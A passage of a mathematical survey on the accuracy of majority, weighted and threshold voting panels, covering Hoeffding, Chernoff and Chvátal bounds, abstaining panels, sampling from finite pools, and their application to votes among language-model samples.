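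If ten of the 19 are right, the panel errs only when both of the chosen voters err, with probability (1 − r)(1 − s). If nine of them are right, the panel is right only when both chosen voters are, with probability rs. Averaging r and s leaves their sum alone and raises their product by (r − s)²/4. It raises (1 − r)(1 − s) by the same amount, since that equals 1 − (r + s) + rs. The two voters become more likely to be right together and more likely to be wrong together, by equal amounts. The panel's accuracy therefore changes by

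((r − s)²/4) × (Pr(nine of the 19 are right) − Pr(ten of the 19 are right)).

The sign depends on whether nine or ten correct votes among the other 19 voters is more likely. The whole panel has 14.7 correct votes on average, so these 19 voters have at least 12.7 on average. The number of correct votes among voters with unequal accuracies follows a Poisson binomial distribution, and *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019) quotes a theorem of Darroch that the most likely value of such a distribution lies within one of its mean. For the 19 voters, the most likely value is therefore at least 12. The probabilities increase up to that value, so ten correct votes are at least as likely as nine, and averaging the two accuracies cannot improve the panel.

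Repeating the step with the most and least accurate voters moves every voter's accuracy towards 0.7 and never raises the panel's accuracy. A panel of equally accurate voters is therefore the worst case, with an accuracy of 0.9736.

### Where the comparison fails

The comparison with equal voters fails when the threshold is too close to the mean. Janson gives a two-trial example, which can be restated as two voters who err with probabilities 1/5 and 3/5. The chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − (4/5)(2/5) = 17/25. If both voters instead err with the average probability, 2/5, the chance is 1 − (3/5)² = 16/25. Equal voters are less likely to produce an error here, so the binomial figure is too low to be a guarantee for the unequal voters.

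Hoeffding's theorem requires the threshold to be at least one vote above the mean number of errors. In this example the mean is 0.8 and the threshold is 1, a difference of only 0.2, so the theorem does not apply. A majority vote can also fail this condition, as the earlier panel with accuracies of 1, 0.325 and 0.325 did.

The Chernoff bound has no such gap. With a = 1/2 and q = 2/5, it is 0.96 for both pairs of voters, which is valid but very loose. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) derives a Chernoff bound for unequal probabilities by first comparing them with the binomial, and so requires the one-vote margin. The geometric-mean argument shows that the Chernoff bound holds without this margin, which matters only when using the exact binomial sum in place of the bound.

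### Weighted votes

If each voter's accuracy is known, a plain majority can waste information. Consider three voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their majority is right 79.2% of the time, less often than the first voter alone. The odds that the first voter is right are 9 to 1, while the combined odds for the other two when they agree are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, so the best rule is always to side with the first.

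If the voters are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives voter j the weight w_j = ln(p_j/(1 − p_j)), the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, and picks the answer with the greater total weight. When all voters are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the rule is the ordinary majority vote.

Berend and Kontorovich bound the error of this rule. Their bounds depend on the accuracies through a single number, the committee potential:

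Φ = the sum of (p_j − 1/2) w_j over all voters.

The weighted vote's error is at most exp(−Φ/2), and it is at least 3/(4(1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ))).

Berend and Kontorovich use a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's, due to Kearns and Saul, that accounts for how unequal each voter's chances of being right and wrong are. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly would not have worked, because it depends only on the range of each weighted vote, not on how unlikely either outcome is. For one voter, the weight cancels and the bound on the error probability is exp(−2(p − 1/2)²), which stays above 0.6 even if the voter is almost infallible. The bound is similarly weak for a panel in which one voter's weight far exceeds the rest.

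For 21 voters at 0.7, Φ is 3.56 and the upper bound is 0.169, between the Chernoff and Hoeffding figures. Weighting helps when accuracies differ. Fourteen voters at 0.8 and seven who guess at random also average 0.7, so bounds based on the average still put the error of their plain majority at no more than 0.160. The optimal weights for the guessers are zero. Φ rises to 5.82, and the bound for the weighted vote drops to 0.054.

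No way of combining the votes can have an error below the lower bound. For 21 voters at 0.7, that bound is only about three in ten million, while the true error is 0.0264. The leading exponents, Φ/2 in the upper bound and 2Φ in the lower, differ by a factor of four, and Berend and Kontorovich show that neither can be improved using Φ alone. Φ/2 is right for many voters who are barely better than chance, and 2Φ is right for a single voter who is nearly perfect. At p = 0.99, that voter's error is 0.01 and exp(−2Φ) is 0.011. Two panels with the same potential can therefore have quite different errors.

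### Votes among samples from a language model

A language model that picks its words at random can give different answers to the same question, so one model can supply every vote in a panel. Each sampled answer is a vote, and p is the chance that a sample answers this particular question correctly. The samples are independent once the model and the question are fixed. Work from 2026 applies the Hoeffding bound to this kind of panel.

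Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, states the Hoeffding bound as a "vote law" for any solver that gives random answers, whether a person, a heuristic or a learned model. If each answer is right with probability p above 1/2, a majority of n independent samples is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²). If p is below 1/2, the majority is right with probability at most exp(−2n(1/2 − p)²).

Aksu uses the panel-size rule to compare voting with checking. At p = 0.55, the rule requires about 1,400 samples to cut the error to 0.001, although about 950 are enough by the exact sum. A checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four with each acceptance. Five independent acceptances in a row therefore reach the same target, using a few dozen calls in total. Even with the exact panel size, voting would take far more calls for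 a solver this close to chance.

For a question with M possible answers, Aksu applies Hoeffding's inequality to the right answer's lead over each rival, then adds the M − 1 error bounds using a union bound. The error is therefore at most (M − 1) exp(−nθ²/2), where n is the number of votes and θ is the smallest expected lead as a share of the votes.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès et al., 2026) proves the same formula for language models, but for a different event. The voters are copies of one model, each with a fixed random bias added to the scores from which it picks its words. The proof also covers ordinary random sampling. The formula bounds the chance that the vote fails to pick the model's most frequent answer, and θ is that answer's lead over the runner-up. The bound does not show whether the most frequent answer is correct.

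In experiments by Dufour and colleagues, a vote among 50 random samples raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on mathematics problems from 63.3% for its single most direct answer to 77.7%. On a chemistry task, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never got above 6.9% by voting, at any setting of the sampling randomness. They attribute such failures to weak models giving correct answers too little probability.

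The p in the bound is the chance of a correct answer on a single question, which can also differ from a model's score on a test. A model that scores 70% because it always solves seven questions in ten and never solves the other three gains nothing from a vote of 21 samples, whereas one with a 70% chance on every question would reach 97.4%. The guarantee can be useless when p is only slightly above one half and the number of samples is modest. With 50 samples at p = 0.55, the Hoeffding bound on the error is 0.78, so it guarantees an accuracy of only 22%, which is lower than a single sample's 55%.

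## Thresholds other than one half

A majority vote treats yes and no alike. Some juries instead need 10 of 12 votes to convict, because convicting an innocent person seems worse than freeing a guilty one. This is a threshold vote, in which a panel of n voters says yes if the share voting yes is at least a, and no otherwise.

When the threshold is not one half, it matters which way a voter tends to err, so one accuracy figure is no longer enough. Let p1 be the probability that a voter says yes when yes is correct, and p0 the probability that a voter says yes when no is correct, with q1 = 1 − p1 and q0 = 1 − p0. In the earlier sections, voters were right with probability p whatever the correct answer, so p1 = p and p0 = 1 − p. The votes are still independent given the correct answer.

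### False acceptance and false rejection

The panel can now fail in two ways. A false rejection is a no when yes is correct, and a false acceptance is a yes when no is correct. If the panel needs k yes votes, where k is the smallest whole number that is at least na, then

false rejection = Pr(fewer than k yes votes, each with probability p1),

false acceptance = Pr(at least k yes votes, each with probability p0).

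Raising the threshold k lowers false acceptance and raises false rejection. With 21 voters, p1 = 0.8 and p0 = 0.3, a unanimity rule accepts about one in 100 billion of the cases it should reject, but it also rejects 99% of the cases it should accept. If one yes is enough, the panel accepts more than 99.9% of the cases it should reject. The economists Sah and Stiglitz formalised this trade-off for organisations that screen proposals, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies it to panels of language models.

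The same trade-off appears with only two voters. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, use a language model that takes audio to classify each speaker at a city council meeting as an official or a member of the public. They run it in several set-ups and combine the answers. On 1,761 speakers whose roles human annotators labelled, two of the set-ups found 70.4% of the public speakers when a "public" label required both to agree, and 85.4% when it required only one. The share of officials mislabelled as public rose from about 4% to about 14%.

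### When a larger panel removes both errors

By the weak law, the share of yes votes in a large panel settles near p1 when yes is correct and near p0 when no is correct. The panel therefore gets both cases right in the limit exactly when

p0 < a < p1.

A large panel rejects almost everything if a is above p1 and accepts almost everything if a is below p0. When a equals p1 or p0, one of the errors tends to 1/2, as in the borderline case of the weak law.

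Adding independent voters drives the error of a majority vote to zero only if p0 < 1/2 < p1, where p1 is the probability that a voter says yes when the correct answer is yes, and p0 is the probability that a voter says yes when it is no. An average accuracy above one half does not ensure this. For example, suppose p1 = 0.9 and p0 = 0.6. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, each voter is right 65% of the time. A majority of 21 voters almost always says yes when the correct answer is yes, but it also says yes 82.6% of the time when the correct answer is no, so it is right in only 58.7% of cases. Adding more voters lowers its accuracy toward 50%, because the panel ends up saying yes to everything.

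Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, works out when the majority of a large panel has a lower error than its average member. When both answers are equally likely and voters are better than chance on average, the majority helps only if the average p1 is at least 1/2 and the average p0 is at most 1/2. If both averages lie on the same side of 1/2, the majority does worse than the average member. Zhu argues against the belief that a vote among many weak classifiers always improves on them, and traces it partly to a misreading of a 1990 theorem by Schapire. Schapire proved that weak classifiers can be turned into an accurate one, but his method builds them in sequence rather than taking a simple majority of existing classifiers.

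Zhu's condition is for voting to help, which is a weaker requirement than for both errors to vanish. When p1 = 1/2 and p0 is below 1/2, the majority is more accurate than its average member but still rejects half of all correct yeses, however large it is. The condition also depends on the two answers being equally likely. Suppose yes is correct in 90% of cases, with p1 = 0.8 and p0 = 0.6. A single voter errs 24% of the time, while a very large majority always says yes and so errs only 10% of the time.

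Zhu concludes that the voters must not be "too weak", but in the example with 0.9 and 0.6 the voters are informative enough and the threshold is in the wrong place. If a yes requires 17 of the 21 votes, the panel wrongly accepts 3.7% of the time and wrongly rejects 5.2%, so the same voters are right in 95.5% of cases. If p1 is even slightly above p0, a large enough panel can reach any accuracy below 100% when the share of votes required for a yes lies between p0 and p1.

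### The balanced threshold

Both errors are tails of a binomial distribution, so the Chernoff argument of the previous section applies to each. For p0 < a < p1,

false rejection ≤ exp(−n D(a||p1)),

false acceptance ≤ exp(−n D(a||p0)).

Moving a towards p1 increases the exponent for false acceptance and shrinks the one for false rejection. The smaller exponent controls the worse of the two bounds, and it is largest where the two are equal. To find that point, set D(a||p1) = D(a||p0). The terms that contain only a cancel, which leaves

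a ln(p1/p0) = (1 − a) ln(q0/q1),

and therefore

a = ln(q0/q1) / ln(p1 q0/(p0 q1)).

This is the balanced threshold. It equals 1/2 when voters are equally good at recognising both answers, so majority vote was the natural rule in the earlier sections.

When the share of yes votes equals the balanced threshold, the votes favour neither answer. Each yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by p1/p0, and each no vote multiplies them by q1/q0. At that share, the product of these factors over all the votes is 1.

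For p1 = 0.8 and p0 = 0.3, the formula gives a threshold of ln 3.5/ln 9.33 = 0.561. With 21 voters that is 11.8 votes, so the panel needs 12 yes votes to decide yes. Each yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 8/3, and each no vote multiplies them by 2/7. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, a 12 to 9 vote for yes leaves odds of 1.6 to 1 in favour of yes, but a bare majority of 11 to 10 leaves odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of no.

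| Yes votes needed | False acceptance | False rejection | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.76% | 0.02% | 6.78% |
| 11 | 2.64% | 0.10% | 2.74% |
| 12 | 0.87% | 0.41% | 1.28% |
| 13 | 0.24% | 1.44% | 1.68% |
| 14 | 0.06% | 4.31% | 4.36% |

Raising the threshold from 11 votes to 12 cuts false acceptance by two thirds, while false rejection rises by a much smaller absolute amount. The sum of the two errors is lowest at 12. In general, the sum is lowest at the balanced threshold, rounded up to a whole number. Engineers use the same result for radios that share a frequency band with a licensed user. Each radio listens and reports one bit, and a central unit decides from the count whether the band is in use. *An Efficient Technique for Protecting Location Privacy of Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Users* (2018) gives the best count as n/(1 + α), rounded up, where α is a ratio of logarithms. Substituting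 p1 and p0 turns this into the formula above.

The guaranteed error rates are much higher than the true rates in the table. At the balanced threshold the exponent is 0.146, and the Chernoff bound for 21 voters is 4.6% for both false acceptance and false rejection. Evaluating the bound at whole vote counts lowers it to 3.6% for false acceptance and 1.8% for false rejection, which is still more than four times the true rates of 0.87% and 0.41%.

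The bound ranks thresholds sensibly. A majority vote among the same voters has an exponent of only 0.087 for false acceptance, so the Chernoff bound requires 53 voters to bring both errors below 1%, compared with 32 at the balanced threshold.

Hoeffding's bound gives an even simpler rule. Its two exponents are 2(p1 − a)² and 2(a − p0)², which are equal halfway between p0 and p1. At that midpoint both errors are at most δ if

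n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ)/(p1 − p0)².

For the example, the midpoint is 0.55, which again means 12 votes out of 21, and the formula gives 37 voters for an error of 1%. The panel size depends on the difference between p1 and p0, not on their individual values. Voters at 0.9 and 0.6 do badly under majority rule, while voters at 0.65 and 0.35 do well, but with the threshold at the midpoint the Hoeffding bound gives 103 voters for a 1% error in both cases.

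### When one error costs more

The balanced threshold suits a case where the two answers are equally likely and the two mistakes equally bad. Li and Hai combine departures from this into one number κ, which is the odds beforehand that no is correct multiplied by the cost of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection. The best rule then accepts when the votes multiply the odds in favour of yes by at least κ. Solved for the number of yes votes, their condition is

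k ≥ n × (balanced threshold) + ln κ / ln(p1 q0/(p0 q1)).

In the running example the denominator is 2.23. If a false acceptance counts ten times as much as a false rejection (κ = 10), the panel needs 12.8 votes to accept, or 13 in practice. For κ = 100 it needs 14. The threshold of 13 for κ = 10 matches the table, where the total with false acceptances counted ten times is 9.1% at 12 votes, 3.9% at 13 and 4.9% at 14.

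The extra term does not grow with n, so a stricter standard requires a fixed number of additional votes, whose share of the panel approaches zero as n grows. List (2004) shows in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that when jurors are equally good at recognising guilt and innocence, the majority's lead over the minority is what matters, whatever the size of the jury. In one example, each juror is right with probability 0.6, one defendant in a thousand is guilty, and the jury should convict only when guilt is at least 99% certain. The jury then needs a lead of 29 votes. A jury of 29 would have to be unanimous, while a jury of 600 could convict with 315 votes, or 52.5%.

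List concludes that it is sounder to define a special majority rule by a required lead than by a required proportion. For any p above 1/2, a fixed lead brings both error probabilities to zero as the jury grows, whereas a two-thirds rule does so only if p is above 2/3. List also allows for other reasons to prefer a proportion, such as protecting minorities or securing wide support for a decision.

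The result depends on the jurors being equally good at both answers, as List also shows. With p1 = 0.8 and p0 = 0.3, a single yes vote and a vote of 11 to 10 both give yes a lead of one. The single vote favours yes by 8 to 3, but the 11 to 10 vote favours no.

Li and Hai tested how much choosing the threshold helps in practice. They had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing code, and separating true answers from common misconceptions. They estimated each model's p1 and p0 on half of the items. For panels of three to nine votes and κ between 1/4 and 4, they then chose the threshold with the lowest predicted loss and measured the actual loss on the other half. On their scale, the majority vote had a loss of 60.25. Thresholds chosen as if the votes were independent reduced it by about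 13%, to 52.50. Allowing for the models' shared errors reduced it further to 50.77, so most of the improvement came from moving the threshold.

### What a supermajority rule does to the guarantee

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority for either answer, and there is no verdict if neither side reaches the threshold. Fey uses this version and counts the lack of a verdict as a failure. With 21 voters, p = 0.7 and a threshold of 14 votes, the probability of a correct verdict is 0.723, compared with 0.974 for a simple majority.

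The guarantee falls much further than the accuracy. The panel averages 14.7 correct votes and fails if it has 13 or fewer, a deviation of only 1.7 votes. Hoeffding's bound on the probability of failure is exp(−2 × 1.7²/21) = 0.76, which guarantees a correct verdict with probability at least 0.24. The Chernoff bound raises this only to 0.27. Measuring the deviation from the average to 14 votes instead of 13 would reduce Hoeffding's guarantee to less than 0.05.

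For a simple majority, the largest losing count is 10 votes, which is 4.7 below the average, and the same calculation guarantees an accuracy of 0.878. The exponent in the bound is proportional to the square of this distance, so raising the threshold until the distance is 1.7 votes divides the exponent by 7.6. The gap between the actual and guaranteed accuracy grows from about 0.10 to 0.48.

A large enough panel restores the guarantee. The distance from 0.7 to two thirds is one sixth of the distance from 0.7 to one half, so Hoeffding's rule requires 36 times as many voters. Guaranteeing a correct verdict 99% of the time takes 2,073 voters under a two-thirds rule and 59 under a simple majority. By the normal approximation, about 1,000 voters are enough for the two-thirds rule.

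The higher threshold makes a wrong verdict less likely, because it now needs 14 wrong votes when the average is 6.3. The probability of a wrong verdict is 0.06%, compared with 2.64% for a simple majority, and Hoeffding's bound guarantees that it is at most 0.35%. The panel gives no verdict in the remaining 27.6% of cases. Fey points out that a stricter rule makes both correct and incorrect decisions less likely, so choosing a threshold involves a trade-off if a wrong decision is worse than none. He leaves that problem to later work.

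### Panels that may abstain

The trade-off is practical for panels of language models because a person can handle the questions on which the models fail to agree. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studies a panel of n independent copies of one model. The panel gives an answer only if at least k copies agree on it and it has more votes than any other answer. Otherwise, the panel abstains.

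Their model of a question has two parameters. Bewilderment, η, is the probability that a copy gives one of many scattered wrong answers. Deceptiveness, δ, is the probability that a copy picks the most tempting wrong answer instead of the right one, given that it does not give a scattered answer. A copy is therefore right with probability (1 − η)(1 − δ) and gives the tempting wrong answer with probability (1 − η)δ. The model assumes that no scattered answer ever gets enough votes to win.

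They measure a panel by its accuracy (the chance of a correct answer), its yield (the chance of any answer) and its trust (the chance that an answer is correct if the panel gives one). Raising k can only reduce accuracy and yield, but it can improve trust. For a yes-or-no question, where η = 0, the 21 voters with p = 0.7 and a threshold of 14 votes have an accuracy of 72.3%, a yield of 72.4% and a trust of 99.9%.

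In the first experiments, 50 copies of Llama3-70B-instruct, an open model from Meta, answered multiplication problems and longer arithmetic expressions without writing out any working. As the voting rule became stricter, trust rose from 0.61 to 0.88 on multiplication and from 0.48 to 0.65 on the longer expressions, but voting was no more accurate than a single copy. When the copies could show their working, voting improved accuracy as well.

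The second test used 500 reports on heart surgery patients from two hospitals in Philadelphia. Copies of the smaller Llama3-8B-instruct had to extract from each report how much blood the left ventricle pumped out with each beat, how severely the mitral valve was narrowed, and how severely it leaked.

| Fact | Accuracy, one copy | Accuracy, panel | Trust, strictest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular ejection fraction | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
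| Mitral narrowing (stenosis) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Mitral leak (regurgitation) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

For the mitral leak, the panel's answers were wrong about 7% of the time under the strictest rules, compared with 30% for a single copy. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call the loss of yield relatively modest and recommend such panels for work like data annotation, where some questions can go unanswered.

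Abstention prevents wrong answers much more effectively on bewildering questions than on deceptive ones. Suppose a bewildering question has η = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, so that 30% of the copies are right, 20% give the tempting wrong answer and the rest scatter. A panel of 21 that needs 11 votes abstains 97.3% of the time and answers wrongly only 0.1% of the time. On a deceptive yes-or-no question that each copy gets right only 30% of the time, a panel of 21 that needs 14 votes answers wrongly 72.3% of the time, and almost every answer it gives is wrong.

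A few deceptive questions can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a higher threshold. Suppose that 90% of the questions in a set have p = 0.7 and 10% have p = 0.3. With a simple majority of 21 votes, 87.9% of the answers are correct. Requiring 14 votes raises accuracy on the answered questions only to 89.9% and leaves more than a quarter of the questions unanswered.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues show that for very large panels the most permissive rule, k = 1, is the most accurate, and that its accuracy on a question tends to 1 if δ is below 0.5, to 0.5 if δ equals 0.5, and to 0 if δ is above 0.5. Bewilderment affects only how fast the accuracy approaches these limits. On the bewildering question above, the right answer leads by a tenth of the votes, and the bound that Aksu uses for a lead over a rival requires about 920 votes to cut the error to 1%. If the rule instead required 11 of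 every 21 votes, a very large panel would always abstain, because only 30% of its copies are right.

Part of the published proof is wrong, although the theorem is correct. To show that the probability of a tie between the right answer and its rival tends to 0, the proof adds upper bounds on the probabilities of the separate ways of tying and takes the limit of each bound. But the number of bounds grows with n, and their sum grows roughly like the logarithm of n. The probability of a tie does tend to 0, because the lead of one answer over the other has a standard deviation that grows like the square root of n, which makes a lead of exactly zero increasingly unlikely.

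By the theorem, the accuracy of a very large panel over a set of questions, leaving aside those with δ exactly 0.5, is the share on which the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. This share limits what voting can achieve, since adding more copies of the same model cannot raise it.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measures how majority voting lowers accuracy when each vote is usually wrong. The study ran the open model GPT-OSS-120B nine times on coding tasks to judge whether the work of AI agents met the items on a checklist, then grouped the items by how often the model was right. On the 19.8% of items that it usually got wrong, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5%, and a majority of seven 2.4%. The figure for nine votes is zero by construction, because the study used the same nine runs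 to select these items.

Different models may get different questions wrong, which is one reason to build a panel from several. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) draws panels of five from 38 models and counts the questions each panel answers correctly, answers wrongly or leaves unanswered when at least t of the five must agree. With t = 3, panels whose members were chosen to produce text in different ways gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than panels of similar ability, and slightly more correct ones.

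## Voters drawn from a finite pool and Chvátal's bound

So far each vote has been a fresh random event, like another sample from a language model. In many panels, though, each voter always gives the same answer to the same question. A random forest, for example, might contain 100 trained decision trees, all of which behave this way. If a program saves time by consulting only 21 trees picked at random, the only randomness is in which trees it picks.

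Suppose a pool contains N voters. On the question at hand, K of them are right and the other M = N − K are wrong. A panel of n voters is drawn without replacement, so nobody sits on it twice, and all C(N, n) possible panels are equally likely. A panel with exactly i wrong votes consists of i of the M wrong voters and n − i of the K right ones, so

Pr(exactly i wrong votes) = C(M, i) C(K, n − i) / C(N, n).

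The number of wrong voters on a panel drawn without replacement from a finite pool follows the hypergeometric distribution. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (George, 2024) gives the example of a vendor who has ten customers, seven of them satisfied, and asks five. If the customers are voters and the satisfied ones are right, the majority of the panel is wrong only when it includes all three wrong voters, which happens in 21 of the 252 possible panels, or 8.3%. The majority of five independent voters, each right with probability 0.7, is wrong 16.3% of the time.

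The average number of wrong votes is nM/N, the same as for independent voters with error rate q = M/N. The variance is smaller, npq(N − n)/(N − 1), because each wrong voter drawn leaves fewer wrong voters in the pool, so the next voter is more likely to be right. For 21 voters drawn from a pool of 100 with 70 right, the variance is 3.52 and the panel's error is 0.0140, compared with 4.41 and 0.0264 for independent voters.

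### What the draw can guarantee

The accuracy of 0.986 is a probability over the choice of panel, with the question and the pool held fixed. It is the chance that the panel agrees with the pool's majority, which is right here because 70 of the 100 voters are right. If only 30 were right, a panel of the same size would be wrong 98.6% of the time. A larger panel is more likely to match the pool's majority, whether or not that majority is right. With 70 right voters in the pool, a panel of 61 is always right, because a wrong majority would need 31 wrong votes and the pool has only 30 wrong voters.

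The formula depends only on K and on the draw being uniform, so the voters don't have to err independently. The 100 trees may have learned from the same data and may share most of their mistakes. We can make the draw uniform with a random number generator, but we can't make trained models independent. However, K varies from question to question and is usually unknown. Voters who are right 70% of the time on average might split into 95 right and 5 wrong on one question, and 20 right and 80 wrong on another.

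### Chvátal's proof for a pool

For independent voters, Chvátal's argument uses the binomial theorem to bound the chance of at least k wrong votes by (p + qτ)^n/τ^k for any τ ≥ 1. The corresponding sum for voters drawn from a finite pool has no such closed form, but Chvátal's *The tail of the hypergeometric distribution* (1979) shows that the same bound holds. Mulzer sets out the steps.

Let W be the number of wrong votes on the panel. We can compute in two ways the expected number of groups of j panel members who are all wrong.

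A panel with W wrong votes contains exactly C(W, j) such groups, so the expected number is the mean of C(W, j).

Alternatively, number the seats on the panel from 1 to n. There are C(n, j) ways to pick j seats, and the chance that wrong voters fill all of them is

(M/N) × ((M − 1)/(N − 1)) × … × ((M − j + 1)/(N − j + 1)) ≤ q^j.

The inequality holds because taking one wrong voter out of the pool can only lower the share of wrong voters in it. Therefore

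mean of C(W, j) ≤ C(n, j) q^j.

For independent voters, the two sides are equal. The table gives both sides for a panel of five drawn from a pool of ten in which three voters are wrong.

| Group size j | Expected all-wrong groups, pool of ten | Independent voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.002 |

The next step turns these counts into a bound on the mean of τ^W. Write τ as 1 + (τ − 1) and expand:

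τ^W = the sum of C(W, j) (τ − 1)^j over j = 0, …, W.

Since τ ≥ 1, every factor (τ − 1)^j is at least zero, so the inequality for C(W, j) applies to each term. Taking means gives

mean of τ^W ≤ the sum of C(n, j) ((τ − 1)q)^j over j = 0, …, n = (1 + (τ − 1)q)^n.

One line of Mulzer's proof has 1 − (τ − 1) where it should have 1 + (τ − 1), but the result is correct. With τ = 2, the panel of five has a mean of 1 + 1.5 + 0.667 + 0.083 = 3.25, and the bound is 1.3^5 = 3.71.

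Because 1 + (τ − 1)q equals p + qτ, dividing by τ^k gives the same bound on Pr(W ≥ k) as for independent voters, and minimizing over τ gives Chvátal's bound, exp(−n D(k/n||q)). This implies the simpler Hoeffding form exp(−2n(k/n − q)²). *Hypergeometric tail inequalities* (Skala, 2013) reports that Chvátal called the simpler form "more elegant but weaker".

Counting all-correct groups instead gives (1 + (τ − 1)p)^n with p = K/N, which bounds the chance of unexpectedly many right votes. *Exact alignment recovery for correlated Erdős-Rényi graphs* (2017) combines the two cases in one lemma, which states that for every τ > 0, the mean of τ^W is no larger for voters drawn from a pool than for independent voters. The proof handles τ below 1 by swapping the labels "right" and "wrong".

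The proof uses only the fact that any j seats are all wrong with probability at most q^j. The bound therefore holds for any votes with this property. Mulzer proves the same extension by another method and calls such votes negatively correlated.

### The missing sampling fraction

Chvátal's bound depends on the panel size and the share of wrong voters but not on the pool size, so it is the same whether 21 voters come from a pool of 30 or a pool of a million. The table shows how much looser this makes the bound when 70% of the pool is right. Both bounds use the exact number of wrong votes at which the majority fails, which is 11.

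| Pool size | Exact panel error | Chvátal | Serfling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.0042 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.0140 | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 0.0251 | 0.102 | 0.117 |
| Unlimited | 0.0264 | 0.102 | 0.122 |

The last column comes from Serfling (1974), in *Probability Inequalities for the Sum in Sampling without Replacement*, who put the sampling fraction into the exponent. If t is the distance between the failing share of wrong votes and q, Serfling's bound is

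exp(−2nt²/(1 − (n − 1)/N)).

Serfling's bound is the Hoeffding bound with the panel size n replaced by n/(1 − (n − 1)/N). For 21 voters from a pool of 100, it equals the Hoeffding bound for 26.25 voters. The correction disappears as the pool grows. Because Serfling's bound starts from Hoeffding's form, it is weaker than Chvátal's for large pools. In this example it is stronger only for pools of up to about 260 voters.

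Serfling's correction is not the best one when the panel takes more than half of the pool. In that case it is better to look at the voters left out. If the panel has too many wrong voters, the remainder has too few, and since the remainder is the smaller group, its share deviates by more. George applies Serfling's inequality to the N − n remaining voters and obtains

exp(−2nt² × nN/((N − n)(n + 1))).

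This bound is tighter than Serfling's exactly when n > N/2. If the panel leaves out only one voter, the bound's exponent is nearly twice Serfling's. Bardenet and Maillard's *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2015) had already improved on Serfling's result, and for yes-or-no votes their bound is the same formula as George's. For 21 voters out of 100, that formula gives 0.079, slightly worse than Serfling's 0.072.

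Serfling's correction factor is 1 − (n − 1)/N, but the exact variance contains the slightly smaller factor 1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1). Greene and Wellner (2017), in *Exponential bounds for the hypergeometric distribution*, ask whether Serfling's bound still holds with the smaller factor, and report that nobody had proved it. Greene's dissertation, *Finite Sampling Exponential Bounds*, proves an improvement to Serfling's inequality for the hypergeometric distribution under some constraints.

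### A pool as a set of unequal independent voters

Although the votes of a panel drawn from a pool depend on one another, their total has exactly the same distribution as the total for some set of independent voters with unequal error rates. The earlier results for such voters therefore also apply to panels drawn from a pool.

Let G(t) be the mean of t^W. If W counts the errors of n independent voters with error rates q_1, …, q_n, then G(t) is the product of the factors 1 − q_j + q_j t. Each factor is zero at t = −(1 − q_j)/q_j, so G has n real zeros. *Mutual information of Contingency Tables and Related Inequalities* (2014) explains why the converse also holds. If G has n real zeros, none of them is positive, because the coefficients of G are probabilities, and so G splits into factors of this form. It remains to show that the hypergeometric G has only real zeros.

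Let f(x) = x^M (1 − x)^(N−M). By the product rule, its n-th derivative at any x between 0 and 1 is a non-zero multiple of G(−(1 − x)/x). Each zero of this derivative between 0 and 1 is therefore the error rate of one independent voter.

We can count the zeros with Rolle's theorem, by which the derivative of a smooth function has a zero between any two zeros of the function. The function f has a zero repeated M times at x = 0, a zero repeated N − M times at x = 1, and none in between. Each differentiation removes one zero from each end and adds one in the interior. After n differentiations there are n separate zeros between 0 and 1, as long as n is at most M and at most N − M. *The number of k-factors of a random regular graph* (2026) uses this count for the case n = M. *Optimal detection of planted stars via a random energy model* (2026) reaches the same conclusion differently, using polynomials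 in several variables whose zeros avoid a certain region, a property that differentiation preserves.

For example, two voters are drawn without replacement from a pool of ten, three of whom are wrong. The draw contains 0.6 wrong voters on average, and both are wrong with probability (3/10) × (2/9) = 1/15. Two independent voters with error rates of about 0.147 and 0.453 make the same number of errors on average and have the same probability of both being wrong. These rates are the solutions of 15x² − 9x + 1 = 0, which are the points between 0 and 1 where the second derivative of x³(1 − x)⁷ is zero.

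Hoeffding's 1956 theorem now applies to pools. Under this theorem, equally accurate voters are the worst case when the threshold is far enough from the mean. A panel of 21 drawn from a pool that is 70% right therefore errs no more often than 21 independent voters with p = 0.7. The binomial sum, 0.0264, is a valid bound for every pool size and is about a quarter of Chvátal's 0.102.

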